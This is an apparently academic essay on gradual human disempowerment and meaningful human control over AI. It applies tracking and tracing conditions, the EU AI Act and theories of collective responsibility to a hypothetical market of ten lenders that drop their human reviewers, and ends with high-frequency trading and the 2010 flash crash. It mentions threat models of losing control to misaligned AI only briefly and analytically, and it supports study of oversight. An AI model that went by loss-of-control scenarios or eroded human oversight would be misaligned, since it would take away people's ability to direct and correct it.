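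Davidson finds gradual disempowerment most convincing when it affects most people but spares those who own capital and direct the AI. If people own all the AI and it earns no wages of its own, the income goes to its human owners, who can use AI to invest it. Governments can tax that income and share it out. He accepts that economic power would probably become very concentrated but doesn't see how everyone could lose it. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

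Duvenaud thinks that ownership offers less protection than this suggests. Someone who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension might. If nobody can earn a wage, people depend much more on the state to protect what they own. He reminded Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example shows that established owners can lose their position, but because the new wealth went to other people, it doesn't show that humans as a group can. Duvenaud acknowledged that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep at least a small share for ever.

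Power can also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. In a December 2025 conversation with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar worried that a small elite could gain real control over the world's political and economic decisions, and she emphasised gradual routes as well as deliberate ones such as military coups. Competing firms could produce this result by replacing workers with AI, if the profits went to a few owners and governments stopped needing everyone else.

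Whether this counts as a loss of human control depends on whose control we mean. Humanity would still have control in the sense that some humans would decide what happens. By Bales's definition, people aren't disenfranchised as a species even if one dictator rules them all. Humanity would also keep its joint ability, because if everyone agreed on something, that would include the rulers. But most people would have lost any influence over the decisions that shape their lives, and they would have lost it to other people.

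## Applying the standard of meaningful human control to a whole economy

If AI obeys its owners while most other people lose their influence, someone could still say that every AI system is under human control. Whether that is fair depends on whose reasons the systems respond to and who is accountable for what they do. Philosophers and engineers have developed a standard called meaningful human control that covers both. They designed it mainly for individual machines, and it is harder to apply to a market.

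### From weapons to a general standard

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human action. Critics argued that such weapons couldn't reliably tell civilians from fighters, that machines should never decide who dies, and that it might be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a war crime. Article 36, a British campaign group, turned these concerns into the principle that humans should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle before anyone had worked out what it required. Keeping a person "in the loop" was not enough, because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no information that would let him decide differently.

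*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, which people have when their own decisions respond to reasons. The paper extends this idea to machines by treating them as part of how people decide. The "system" therefore includes the machine's operators and the institutions around it, and this whole system has to meet two conditions.

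- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

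A system can give correct answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error. It was actually detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing fails if no single person has both kinds of understanding. A weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider such a weapon outside meaningful human control, even if everyone involved means well.

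The relevant reasons can belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator. They don't have to be good reasons, so a system can meet the standard and still do great harm. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is partly why he is guilty.

### Immediate intentions and distant reasons

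*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places reasons on a scale by how directly they influence what a system does. A driver's intention to brake now is the most direct. Plans, such as getting home safely, are less direct, and social norms and values are less direct still. On this view a company or a state can also control a car, because governments express their reasons through laws that constrain drivers.

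Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise, killing the Tesla's driver. The car responded to his immediate intentions, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car was not designed to pull over when he ignored its warnings to stay alert. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, provided it responds to their more distant reasons.

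They describe one possible design, a car that follows the driver's immediate intention only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant reason. In their example, a tired man named John tries to drive past an accident, but his car pulls over because the law requires him to help. They don't insist that cars should work this way, since people can reasonably disagree about which reasons should take priority.

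*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers could aim for. A system should have explicit moral limits on where it operates, and the people and AI within it should have compatible understandings of the task and of each other's abilities. Records should link the AI's actions to the human decisions behind them. Finally, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A lender breaks this rule if it makes an employee answer for a model that she isn't allowed to switch off, or lets her overrule a model that she doesn't understand.

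More recent work examines AI agents, which carry out long series of small steps. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full diary, but by the end of the week it has turned away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, although she might not object to any single refusal.

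If she approved every message herself, the agent would save her little time. If she only reviewed its work every few weeks, she would learn of the damage too late. Baum and colleagues suggest that she write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter to her and when it must ask her. She would revise these instructions after seeing what it did.

Researchers have not yet settled on a list of requirements for meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of work on health care, found that researchers often cite tracking and tracing but do not consistently identify which conditions are essential.

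### One loan, one lender and ten lenders

A single loan decision can fail the standard in the same way as the wolf classifier. When house prices are rising, homeowners who fall behind on a loan can often sell at a profit and repay it. A model trained on data from those years may associate homeownership with repayment, even though that link depends on rising prices. If the lender wants to lend only to people who can afford the repayments and doesn't know about this flaw, the decision doesn't track the lender's reasons.

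But the lender's head of lending may know about the flaw and accept it because she has calculated that the loans will earn more before prices fall than the lender will lose afterwards. If she would tighten the model after changing her mind, the decision tracks her reasons. If she also understands the model and accepts that people may blame her for the lender's losses, the decision meets the tracing condition too.

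For a whole lender, the danger is a pattern like the professor's refusals. Each loan may look sound even if a third of the borrowers work for the same factory. The head of lending can address this because she can see all the lender's loans and change the model's instructions. She might require a person to step in whenever more than 5% of new loans depend on one employer.

Suppose all ten lenders pass at both levels. On the earlier figures, they all still drop their reviewers, and each loses $7 million a year.

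We can test tracking by changing the reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If each lender's decision added $25 million to the market's losses instead of $10 million, the lender would bear a tenth of that, $2.5 million, which is still less than the $3 million it saves. All ten would still drop their reviewers, although each would lose a net $22 million. The lenders' shared reason to keep reviewers would be much stronger, but the market would behave as before.

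A lender would keep its reviewers only if dropping them added more than $30 million to the market's losses. But the lenders as a group lose money once those added losses exceed $3 million. Between $3 million and $30 million, the market doesn't track their shared reason to avoid a crash. Tracking in a market is therefore a matter of degree, and it gets worse with more competitors because each bears a smaller share of the harm.

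Tracing fails for a different reason. Each head of lending understands her own model but may know little about the other nine, which are trade secrets. A university economist might understand how all ten would fail together, but she has no part in designing or using them, and nobody would hold her responsible. Even if the ten heads shared everything they knew, each would answer only for her own lender.

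### Whose reasons count

The claim that every lender passes assumes that the relevant reasons are the lender's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the unlawful attack supports this assumption, because a reckless lender that knows what it is doing is in much the same position as the commander. But the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful control has to track *normative* reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not they move anyone to act. The danger to the rest of the market is plausibly such a reason. If so, a lender that ignores it fails the standard even when assessed individually rather than as part of the whole market.

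Veluwenkamp also identifies a drawback of this view in *Reasons for meaningful human control*. In some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, the same normative reasons apply to everyone. We can't tell who controls a system from the fact that it tracks such reasons, so tracking would no longer help establish who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons come from a person's role, such as a supervisor's duty to her students. A banking regulator has such a duty to prevent a crash, but it is less clear that any one of the ten lenders does.

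People also disagree about whose reasons should count. Shareholders want profit, applicants want loans, savers want safety and reviewers want to keep their jobs. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* criticises the tracking condition for leaving open whose reasons matter and how to weigh them, and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats the choice as one for society to make. The exercise-of-control reading is convincing if the owners' reasons are the relevant ones, while the loss-of-control reading depends on the relevant reasons being those that everyone in the market shares. The standard can't settle which reading is right, because people have to decide whose reasons count before they can apply it.

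*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes building collective decision-making into the development and deployment of AI systems. For example, a lender could let savers and borrowers vote on how cautious its model should be. This would widen the range of reasons that the lender's model tracks. But if savers voted for caution, the lender might lose business to nine competitors that hadn't held a vote, so the market as a whole might still not reflect what most savers wanted.

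### Whether markets without AI ever passed

Markets respond very well to some human reasons. If people in a city want more bread and can pay for it, prices rise and bakers bake more. Markets respond much less well to the wishes of people who can't pay, or to harm to strangers. Nobody both understands and is responsible for a city's whole supply of bread, so the bread market has probably never met the tracing condition.

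The Staffordshire pottery firms that petitioned for limits on working hours are an even clearer example of a market failing the standard without AI. The owners themselves shared the reason for limiting hours, but the market did not track it. If every competitive market in history fails the standard, we learn little about what AI has changed by finding that an economy that uses AI fails it too.

One option is to apply the standard only to systems that somebody deploys for a purpose. Baum and colleagues limit their account to cases where someone in a definite role delegates a task, and nobody delegated a task to the lending market as a whole. This restriction fits the collective-action reading, because the market's failure would then be a lack of coordination rather than a loss of meaningful control. But it also means that certifying each AI system in an economy would not show that the economy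 is under human control.

Another reply is that a regulator can provide what the market lacks. The closest precedent is Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. City traffic resembles a market because thousands of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians pursue their own aims and nobody directs them all. Mecacci and colleagues argue that people can control such a system as a whole, even when they aren't doing anything, as long as it responds to their reasons and they understand it and accept responsibility. These people could include the policy-makers who write the traffic rules. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also includes legislators among the people whose will may lie behind a system's behaviour.

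The potteries fit this reply, since Parliament responded to the reason that had no effect on their market. For the lenders, a regulator would need to know how all ten models behave when house prices fall, have the power to change them, and accept that the public will blame it for a crash. A regulator that inspects the models one by one may never learn that they share a mistake. If the public expects the regulator to prevent crashes but the law gives it no access to the models, it has more responsibility than ability, which violates Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property.

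Mecacci and colleagues also describe how companies can take over part of a legislature's role without anyone intending it. If manufacturers train cars to imitate human drivers, and most drivers speed on a certain road, the cars will speed there too. The manufacturers will in effect have changed the speed limit, though no voter authorized them to. Lenders could do the same by training their models on one another's past decisions. If most lenders used to break a rule about checking incomes, the models would break it too.

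A third reply is to compare a market before and after delegation instead of asking whether it meets the standard. If better AI raised each lender's saving from $3 million to $5 million, the market would fail to respond to the shared reason when the harm was between $5 million and $50 million. The harm could then grow much larger before any lender responded. Delegation would have made tracking worse in a market that was never fully under control.

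The comparison could also favour AI. A regulator that wanted safer lending used to depend on hundreds of loan officers learning and following a new rule. With its own channel to ten models, it might change the whole market's lending in an afternoon. The comparative test is the most useful of the three replies because it separates the effect of AI from the ordinary faults of markets. But a market could pass the test by being no worse than a bad predecessor.

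### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The nearest legal counterpart to the standard is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess whether people are creditworthy, so the lenders' models would count if they operated in the EU. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

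This duty does not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the deadline for credit models and most other stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline last updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

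The delay did not change what the oversight duty requires. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas people who worry about competitive delegation are more likely to think it demands too little.

Article 14 puts most of the work on the companies that supply AI, which must build oversight measures into a system or tell its users which measures to take. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act imposes only minimal obligations to carry out those measures on the organisations that use the system. A lender is usually one of these organisations, and it is the one that saves money by doing less oversight.

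*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that the drafters had in mind a relatively bounded system that presents a result to a person. When one AI agent passes work to another, which passes it to a third, it is possible that no person sees the steps in between. European standards bodies still have to define what effective oversight means in such a case.

Article 14 would be a poor fit for the ten lenders even if none of them used chains of agents, because its oversight duty applies to each high-risk system separately. Every lender could appoint a trained supervisor who understood its model and could stop it, and the ten models would still fail together. The oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the supervisor's own system, so a supervisor who studied the other nine models would be going well beyond her job. This limit of Article 14 is not necessarily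 a gap in European law, because other laws, such as those on bank capital, deal with threats to the financial system as a whole.

### Approval without influence

A person can also have the authority to decide but little effect on the decision. Tony Bader, a technology company executive, describes this in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). One of his examples is a credit officer who studies a risk score and then approves a loan. The AI has already selected the evidence she sees and set the default, and disagreeing would take her extra work. Bader's argument includes no new data, but it fits both the evidence that people often defer to AI recommendations and Moon and Boudreaux's account of AI agenda control.

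Tracking helps to identify such cases. Suppose an officer has authority over 1,000 applications. The model rejects 700 without showing them to her and recommends approving the other 300. She overturns three of those recommendations. If she came to believe that people who once went bankrupt deserve a second chance, the 700 rejections would not change. The system barely tracks her reasons, although her name is on every decision.

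The lending model may track the reasons of someone other than the officer very well. If the directors chose the model's cut-off score and would change it when their views changed, they control the rejections. An officer's nominal approval therefore doesn't show that humans have lost control of lending, but it hides which humans have it. It can also direct blame at the wrong person. Mecacci and colleagues warn that car manufacturers could shift responsibility onto drivers through contracts that require constant attention, which drivers can hardly maintain.

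*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes more broadly that control depends on the whole arrangement of people and technology, and that putting a human in the chain of decisions doesn't establish it. People don't have to approve every action, either. Limits on what a system may do, automatic monitoring and rehearsed emergency responses can all preserve control, as long as people can still restrain the system when conditions change.

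Bader recommends that companies record what an AI system ranked, filtered or set as the default, as well as who approved the result. Employees should have enough evidence to disagree and a practical way to do so, and companies should keep training juniors even when automation looks cheaper. A lender could go further by having its officers decide a random sample of applications before seeing the model's score, which would show how often the score changes their minds.

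## Who is responsible when everyone contributed

Good records can show who at a lender chose its model, set its cut-off score and approved its loans. They are much less help in assigning responsibility when ten lenders have contributed to one crash, because each can truthfully say that the other nine contributed too. Some may add that their models behaved in ways nobody expected.

Whether people are to blame also seems relevant to whether they lost control, because we don't usually blame people for things they couldn't control. If humans are fully responsible for a world they no longer direct, that might suggest they had control of it all along.

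### Many hands and unpredictable machines

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees quote his remark that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the results. In a 2015 book, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart described the problem as one where it can be reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any one member responsible.

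A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias applied the idea to learning machines in 2004. According to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), he argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that people lack both when a machine keeps learning in use. He concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that no one is responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

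In the original lending example, many lenders contribute to the outcome, but each model does what its lender expects. A monopoly lender would be the only contributor, but its model could retrain itself every night and begin rejecting good applicants for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Competitive delegation can produce both problems together, because it adds contributors and gives each of them a reason to skip the tests that would have revealed how its model behaves.

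AI also adds contributors within each firm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the parties behind one automated car, including the driver, the manufacturer, two software suppliers, the other drivers whose data trained the system, and three public agencies. *Uncovering the gap* goes further and argues that the supposedly new problem is really the problem of many hands, unless we accept that collective agents can themselves be responsible.

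### Six of ten

Most accounts of responsibility require that a person contributed to the outcome, knew or should have known what might happen, controlled their own conduct and had a reasonable alternative.

The lenders meet most of these conditions easily. They could all study the same figures, and their directors deliberated before voting. The first nine could have kept their reviewers and stayed in business. The tenth could not, so it has a good excuse, and its choice was arguably not voluntary for much the same reason.

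On the earlier figures, each lender adds $10 million to the market's losses, so each clearly contributes. It is harder to say whether each contributes when the harm comes all at once. Suppose a fall in house prices brings down the market if six or more of the ten lenders have dropped their reviewers, but not if fewer have. All ten have dropped them, and prices fall. If any one lender had kept its reviewers, the other nine would still have brought the market down. No single lender made a difference, although together they obviously caused the failure.

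Under a test legal theorists use for such cases, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The decisions of any six of the ten lenders were enough to make the market fail, whatever the other four did. Five would not have been enough, so each of the six decisions was necessary to that set. Every lender belongs to at least one such set, so every lender is a cause.

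*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) illustrates the test with a rescue in which three walkers lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger, although two could have lifted it. No single walker was needed, but it would be absurd for the jogger to thank none of them.

In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) discuss a harmful counterpart, taken from Gunnar Björnsson. Three people, unaware of each other, each pour a substance into a lake, and two portions are enough to poison it. Fischer and Ravizza's condition for guidance control over an outcome seems to excuse all three, because the lake would still be poisonous if any one of them had held back. Van de Poel and Sand think this verdict is wrong, and suggest requiring only that the person's act makes the difference in some possible scenario. For a lender, this is the scenario in which exactly five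 others have dropped their reviewers.

Braham and van Hees admit that this condition may be too weak. If the lenders dropped their reviewers because enough borrowers preferred quick decisions, each of those borrowers may count as a cause. Most of them would still not be responsible under the other conditions, since a borrower who wants an answer by Friday can hardly know how ten models behave in a crash. The conditions are not meant to measure *how much* responsibility anyone bears.

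Their full account also requires that the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause. A lender has such an alternative because it can keep its reviewers, even if the market then fails without its contribution. Braham and van Hees apply the account to Hardin's pasture, where a herder can usually bring fewer animals without letting his family starve. They prove that if every herder had a reasonable way to avoid contributing, at least one of them is responsible for the ruined pasture, and all of them are if they all contributed. By the same reasoning, the first nine lenders are all responsible for the market's failure.

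### "If we hadn't, a rival would have"

A lender's directors might accept that they contributed but reply that a rival would have done the same. If they had kept their reviewers, their customers would have gone to quicker lenders, and the number of unchecked loans would hardly have changed.

Braham and van Hees answer this kind of excuse with an example of two snipers who shoot the same victim. The second would have fired whatever the first did, so the first couldn't have saved the victim. Braham and van Hees still hold him responsible, because he could have avoided being one of the killers. The same is true when the rival is only standing by. In another of their examples, one assassin poisons the victim in the morning while a second waits with a gun in case the first loses his nerve. The second never fires, and nobody would think his presence makes the poisoner innocent.

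If the excuse worked for one lender, it would work for all ten, and no one would be to blame for a crash that ten boards had knowingly risked. The excuse still has some merit, because it's unreasonable to demand that a lender hold back when doing so would ruin it and achieve nothing. But this mainly helps the tenth lender, which already had an excuse. The sixth lender to drop its reviewers has a much weaker one, because the market was still safe when its directors voted and they could only guess what the remaining four would do.

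Some firms claim instead that they delegate more carefully than their rivals would. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, distinguish excuses, which remove blame for a wrong act, from justifications, which show that the act wasn't wrong. "A rival would have done it worse" is a justification, so the firm needs evidence that it is more careful and that it takes business from careless rivals rather than adding to the total risk.

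### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

Braham and van Hees define a responsibility void as an outcome for which no individual is responsible. In 2011 they showed that committee decisions can produce voids, but only in unusual circumstances.

One kind of void comes from reasonable mistakes. Suppose the lenders keep their use of AI secret, and each has good evidence that only four rivals have dropped their reviewers. Each concludes that it can safely become the fifth. All ten drop their reviewers, the market fails, and none is to blame. Braham and van Hees thought such cases too peculiar to worry about in committees, but later accepted that this reassurance is not very convincing elsewhere. Such cases aren't peculiar in a market where firms hide how much they rely on AI. A public register of lenders that still have reviewers would remove the excuse of ignorance and make an agreement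 easier to reach.

Another kind depends on what people may reasonably be expected to do. It can arise in a discursive dilemma, like the three lenders' vote on bringing back their reviewers. Philip Pettit describes three employees deciding whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device. They vote separately on each reason for buying it and end up making a sacrifice that all three oppose. He concludes that the spouses of the less well-off workers can blame only the group. Braham and van Hees reply that this depends on whether the employees had to vote honestly, since each could have voted against every reason. The lenders can't excuse themselves by saying they had to vote honestly, because honesty didn't require them to dismiss anybody.

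Voids can also occur without a committee. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and they go to different places. Neither is responsible for the failure, since neither had a choice that was more likely to succeed. This failure is harmless, but Braham and van Hees point out that similar ones can matter a great deal. They cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who considers a coordination problem among Indian sharecroppers one of the sources of poverty.

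In *Voids or Fragmentation* they prove a more general result. No procedure for combining several people's choices can guarantee all three of the following:

- nobody is a dictator, meaning someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do;
- there is never a void, so that for every feature of the outcome at least one person is responsible;
- everyone who is responsible for any feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

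When the third condition fails, responsibility is fragmented. Suppose a university department's vote on three candidates ends in a tie, and the chair breaks it by choosing Ben. Ben works in the same field as Alice, while Charlie, the other man, works in a different one. Someone who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring in that field but not for hiring a man. The reverse is true of someone who voted for Charlie, and only the chair is responsible for the whole outcome.

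Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids or a dictator. In the lenders' market, one firm might be responsible for the lack of human review and another for lending too much to one factory's workers, even if both contributed to the same crash. Making a single person responsible for the whole result requires giving that person power over all of it. A regulator with clear powers has some of that power, although no banking regulator can force any outcome it likes.

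### Four gaps and their critics

People want more than blame after something goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and only one concerns blame.

In a *culpability gap*, no one can fairly be blamed. In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their decisions to each other, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI system's diagnosis. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention private contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain why their systems for allocating welfare benefits in some American states had failed. In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build or use AI don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

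If the first nine lenders are to blame, their market has no culpability gap, but it may well have other responsibility gaps. Lenders that hide their models from rivals also hide them from applicants. A manager who spends money to protect the whole market gets little of it back, so competition weakens the motivation that active responsibility requires. The gap in active responsibility matters most for preventing a crash because it opens before any harm occurs.

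Several philosophers doubt that AI creates gaps in blame. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that military commanders can have enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for the harm these cause. Daniel Tigard (2021) thinks the ways we hold people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Peter Königs (2022) asks those who believe in the gaps to say more clearly when they occur and why they would be so bad. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) argues that the real challenge is an abundance of responsible agents. This fits the lenders' market rather well, since eighty directors voted on the decisions and suppliers and regulators also contributed.

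Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame, and that in other cases people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Their 2024 paper argues that blame is appropriate only if there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can't be a reason to do something impossible. It is therefore a contradiction to say that blame is appropriate when there is nobody to blame.

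The argument succeeds against that definition of a gap, but people can also worry that those responsible for a harm bear too little responsibility between them to match it. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses cases where this seems true, such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Ten slightly careless lenders could likewise cause an enormous crash. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can reply that a terrible result doesn't prove that anyone behaved terribly. Even if they are right about blame, borrowers who lost their homes still need someone to compensate them.

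### The drunk driver

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a *control gap*, which exists when an agent has less control than it morally ought to have. One of their examples is a drunk driver, who exposes other people to an unacceptable risk because alcohol has weakened his judgement and slowed his reactions.

A drunk driver who hits someone may have been unable to brake in time. He is still to blame, because he could have stayed sober or taken a taxi. His responsibility comes from the control he had earlier in the evening, and it includes responsibility for losing that control.

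People can therefore be fully responsible for an outcome and also have lost control of it. The lenders could restore human review by agreement until the fourth team of former reviewers was gone. If house prices fall after that, the directors who dismissed the reviewers may be entirely to blame for a market they can no longer make safe. Human responsibility supports the collective-action reading's claim that people failed to coordinate, but the claim that they still have control needs a separate argument. The exercise-of-control reading fits the beginning of the story, since the driver was exercising control when he ordered his drinks.

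People can also lose control without being to blame. The Skolt Sámi lost much of their control over their own economy after they adopted the snowmobile, but they couldn't have known this would happen. Whether people are responsible is therefore a separate question from whether they still have control.

The comparison with the driver is limited because he could have stopped himself, whereas no lender could stop the other nine. Each lender is responsible at most for losing control of its own lending and for its part in what happened to the market. The driver's loss of control is also temporary, but the reviewers who retired won't come back. And if Lee is right that nobody was steering in the first place, the lenders had no collective control to lose and only sped up a process that was already dangerous.

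One party can also be responsible for what another does. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that a person who sabotages another driver's car may be indirectly to blame for the accident. The nine lenders didn't intend to harm the tenth, but they left it unable to afford its reviewers. If they could have foreseen this, they may share the blame for its decision.

### A duty to build the missing agreement

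The tenth lender couldn't have survived if it had kept its reviewers, so it has an excuse for dropping them. But it could have asked for a rule that bound all ten lenders, and it doesn't have the same excuse for staying silent.

Van de Poel and Sand argue that people can sensibly take responsibility for things they don't yet control. Their example is a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She has no power to install speed bumps, and it would be unfair to blame her for their absence. But she can organise her neighbours or run for the city council, and so gain the control she needs. Taking responsibility in this way is usually admirable rather than required. It can become a duty when the danger is serious or urgent, when someone is unusually able to help, or when they are already connected to the problem, for example because they are partly to blame.

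All three considerations apply to a large lender that dropped its reviewers early. The danger is serious, regulators will listen to the lender, and the lender helped create the problem. Van de Poel and Sand likewise think that individuals have some responsibility for ensuring that countries reach collective agreements on climate change, although no individual can control the climate.

A person can fulfil this duty without succeeding. Following the political theorist Robert Goodin, van de Poel and Sand say that a person responsible for seeing to something must make sure that a suitable process is under way, check on it and step in when it stops working. The Staffordshire potters who petitioned for limits on working hours did much of this. They couldn't pass the law themselves, and they would have deserved little blame if Parliament had refused. If two lenders drop their reviewers under pressure,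 the one that lobbies against a rule requiring reviewers is much more to blame than the one that campaigns for it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the duty to close control gaps also falls on those who shape the conditions in which artificial agents operate, such as competition agencies. If competition law prevents lenders from making a safety agreement among themselves, the officials who enforce that law may share responsibility for the result.

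### Liability without fault

Someone can owe compensation without deserving blame. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a man who hits another person during an unexpected seizure. Nobody should blame him, but once he recovers he ought to help the injured person and call a doctor. *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (Adams, 2014) defends the underlying moral idea that people can be responsible for bad outcomes that were not their fault.

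A whole group can also be liable for what some of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lists this among the kinds of collective responsibility that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished. Deposit insurance is somewhat similar, because sound banks pay into a fund that protects the customers of failed ones.

Such rules can change what the ten lenders do. Suppose house prices fall in one year out of ten, and a market failure then costs people outside the lending business $400 million. The law divides this cost equally among all lenders without reviewers, whether or not any of them made a difference. If all ten have dropped their reviewers, each expects to pay $40 million once a decade, or $4 million a year, to save $3 million a year. Leaving aside the lenders' own losses in a crash, any of them would do better to restore its reviewers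 and owe nothing.

Lenders would keep restoring reviewers until only five lacked them. The market would then be safe, and nobody would owe anything. If the law instead required proof that a particular lender had made the difference, all ten would escape liability and have no reason to change.

This works only if the lenders can pay. A lender with $20 million left after a crash can't pay more than that, so it expects to lose at most $2 million a year and still gains by dropping its reviewers. The law could require it to buy insurance, which would help if insurers charged more to lenders without reviewers.

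The European Union has extended liability without fault to AI, but not in a way that would cover this crash. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and if two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. But the directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, not purely financial losses. It also applies mainly to companies that make or supply products, and most lenders only use them. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims against companies that provide or use AI, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the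 proposal.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting such legal tools to solve the whole problem. A lender could treat the payments as a cost of doing business, and its directors would never have to explain to a borrower why nobody had checked her loan.

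## What finance, AI laboratories and armed forces show

The ten lenders are hypothetical, but stock traders, AI companies and armies have handed decisions to machines while watching their rivals do the same. In each case it matters who chose to delegate and under what pressure, whether one party could stop delegating alone, whether all could stop together, and whether they did.

### The speed race in finance

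By the late 2000s, computer programs had replaced most human dealers on American stock and futures markets. Most of these programs followed fixed rules, so few people would call them AI today, but they took over people's decisions about when to buy and sell.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines the profits that the fastest trading firms compete for. A futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York follow the same index of large American companies. When the price moves in one city, whoever reaches the other city first can trade there at the old price. In 2005 such a chance typically lasted 97 milliseconds, and by 2011 it lasted 7. The typical profit from each chance hardly changed, so firms were paying for speed to win profits no larger than before. Budish and his colleagues estimated the total at about $75 million a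 year for this one pair. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

Economists have described the race for trading speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Trading firms would all do better if none of them bought speed, but a dealer who posts prices and stays slow loses money to faster firms whenever news arrives. Opting out costs other investors less. A pension fund doesn't need to win a race over milliseconds, and in 2016 American regulators approved an exchange, IEX, that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds to reduce the advantage of speed.

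The exchanges together, or a regulator, could end the race. Budish and his colleagues proposed collecting orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then trading them all at one price, so that being a microsecond faster would rarely matter. American regulators did not impose this. Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to match orders every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimated from London data that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets.

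### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, according to joint findings that the two American market regulators published that September. The company had set the program to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The company had previously sold 75,000 contracts partly by hand, which took more than five hours.

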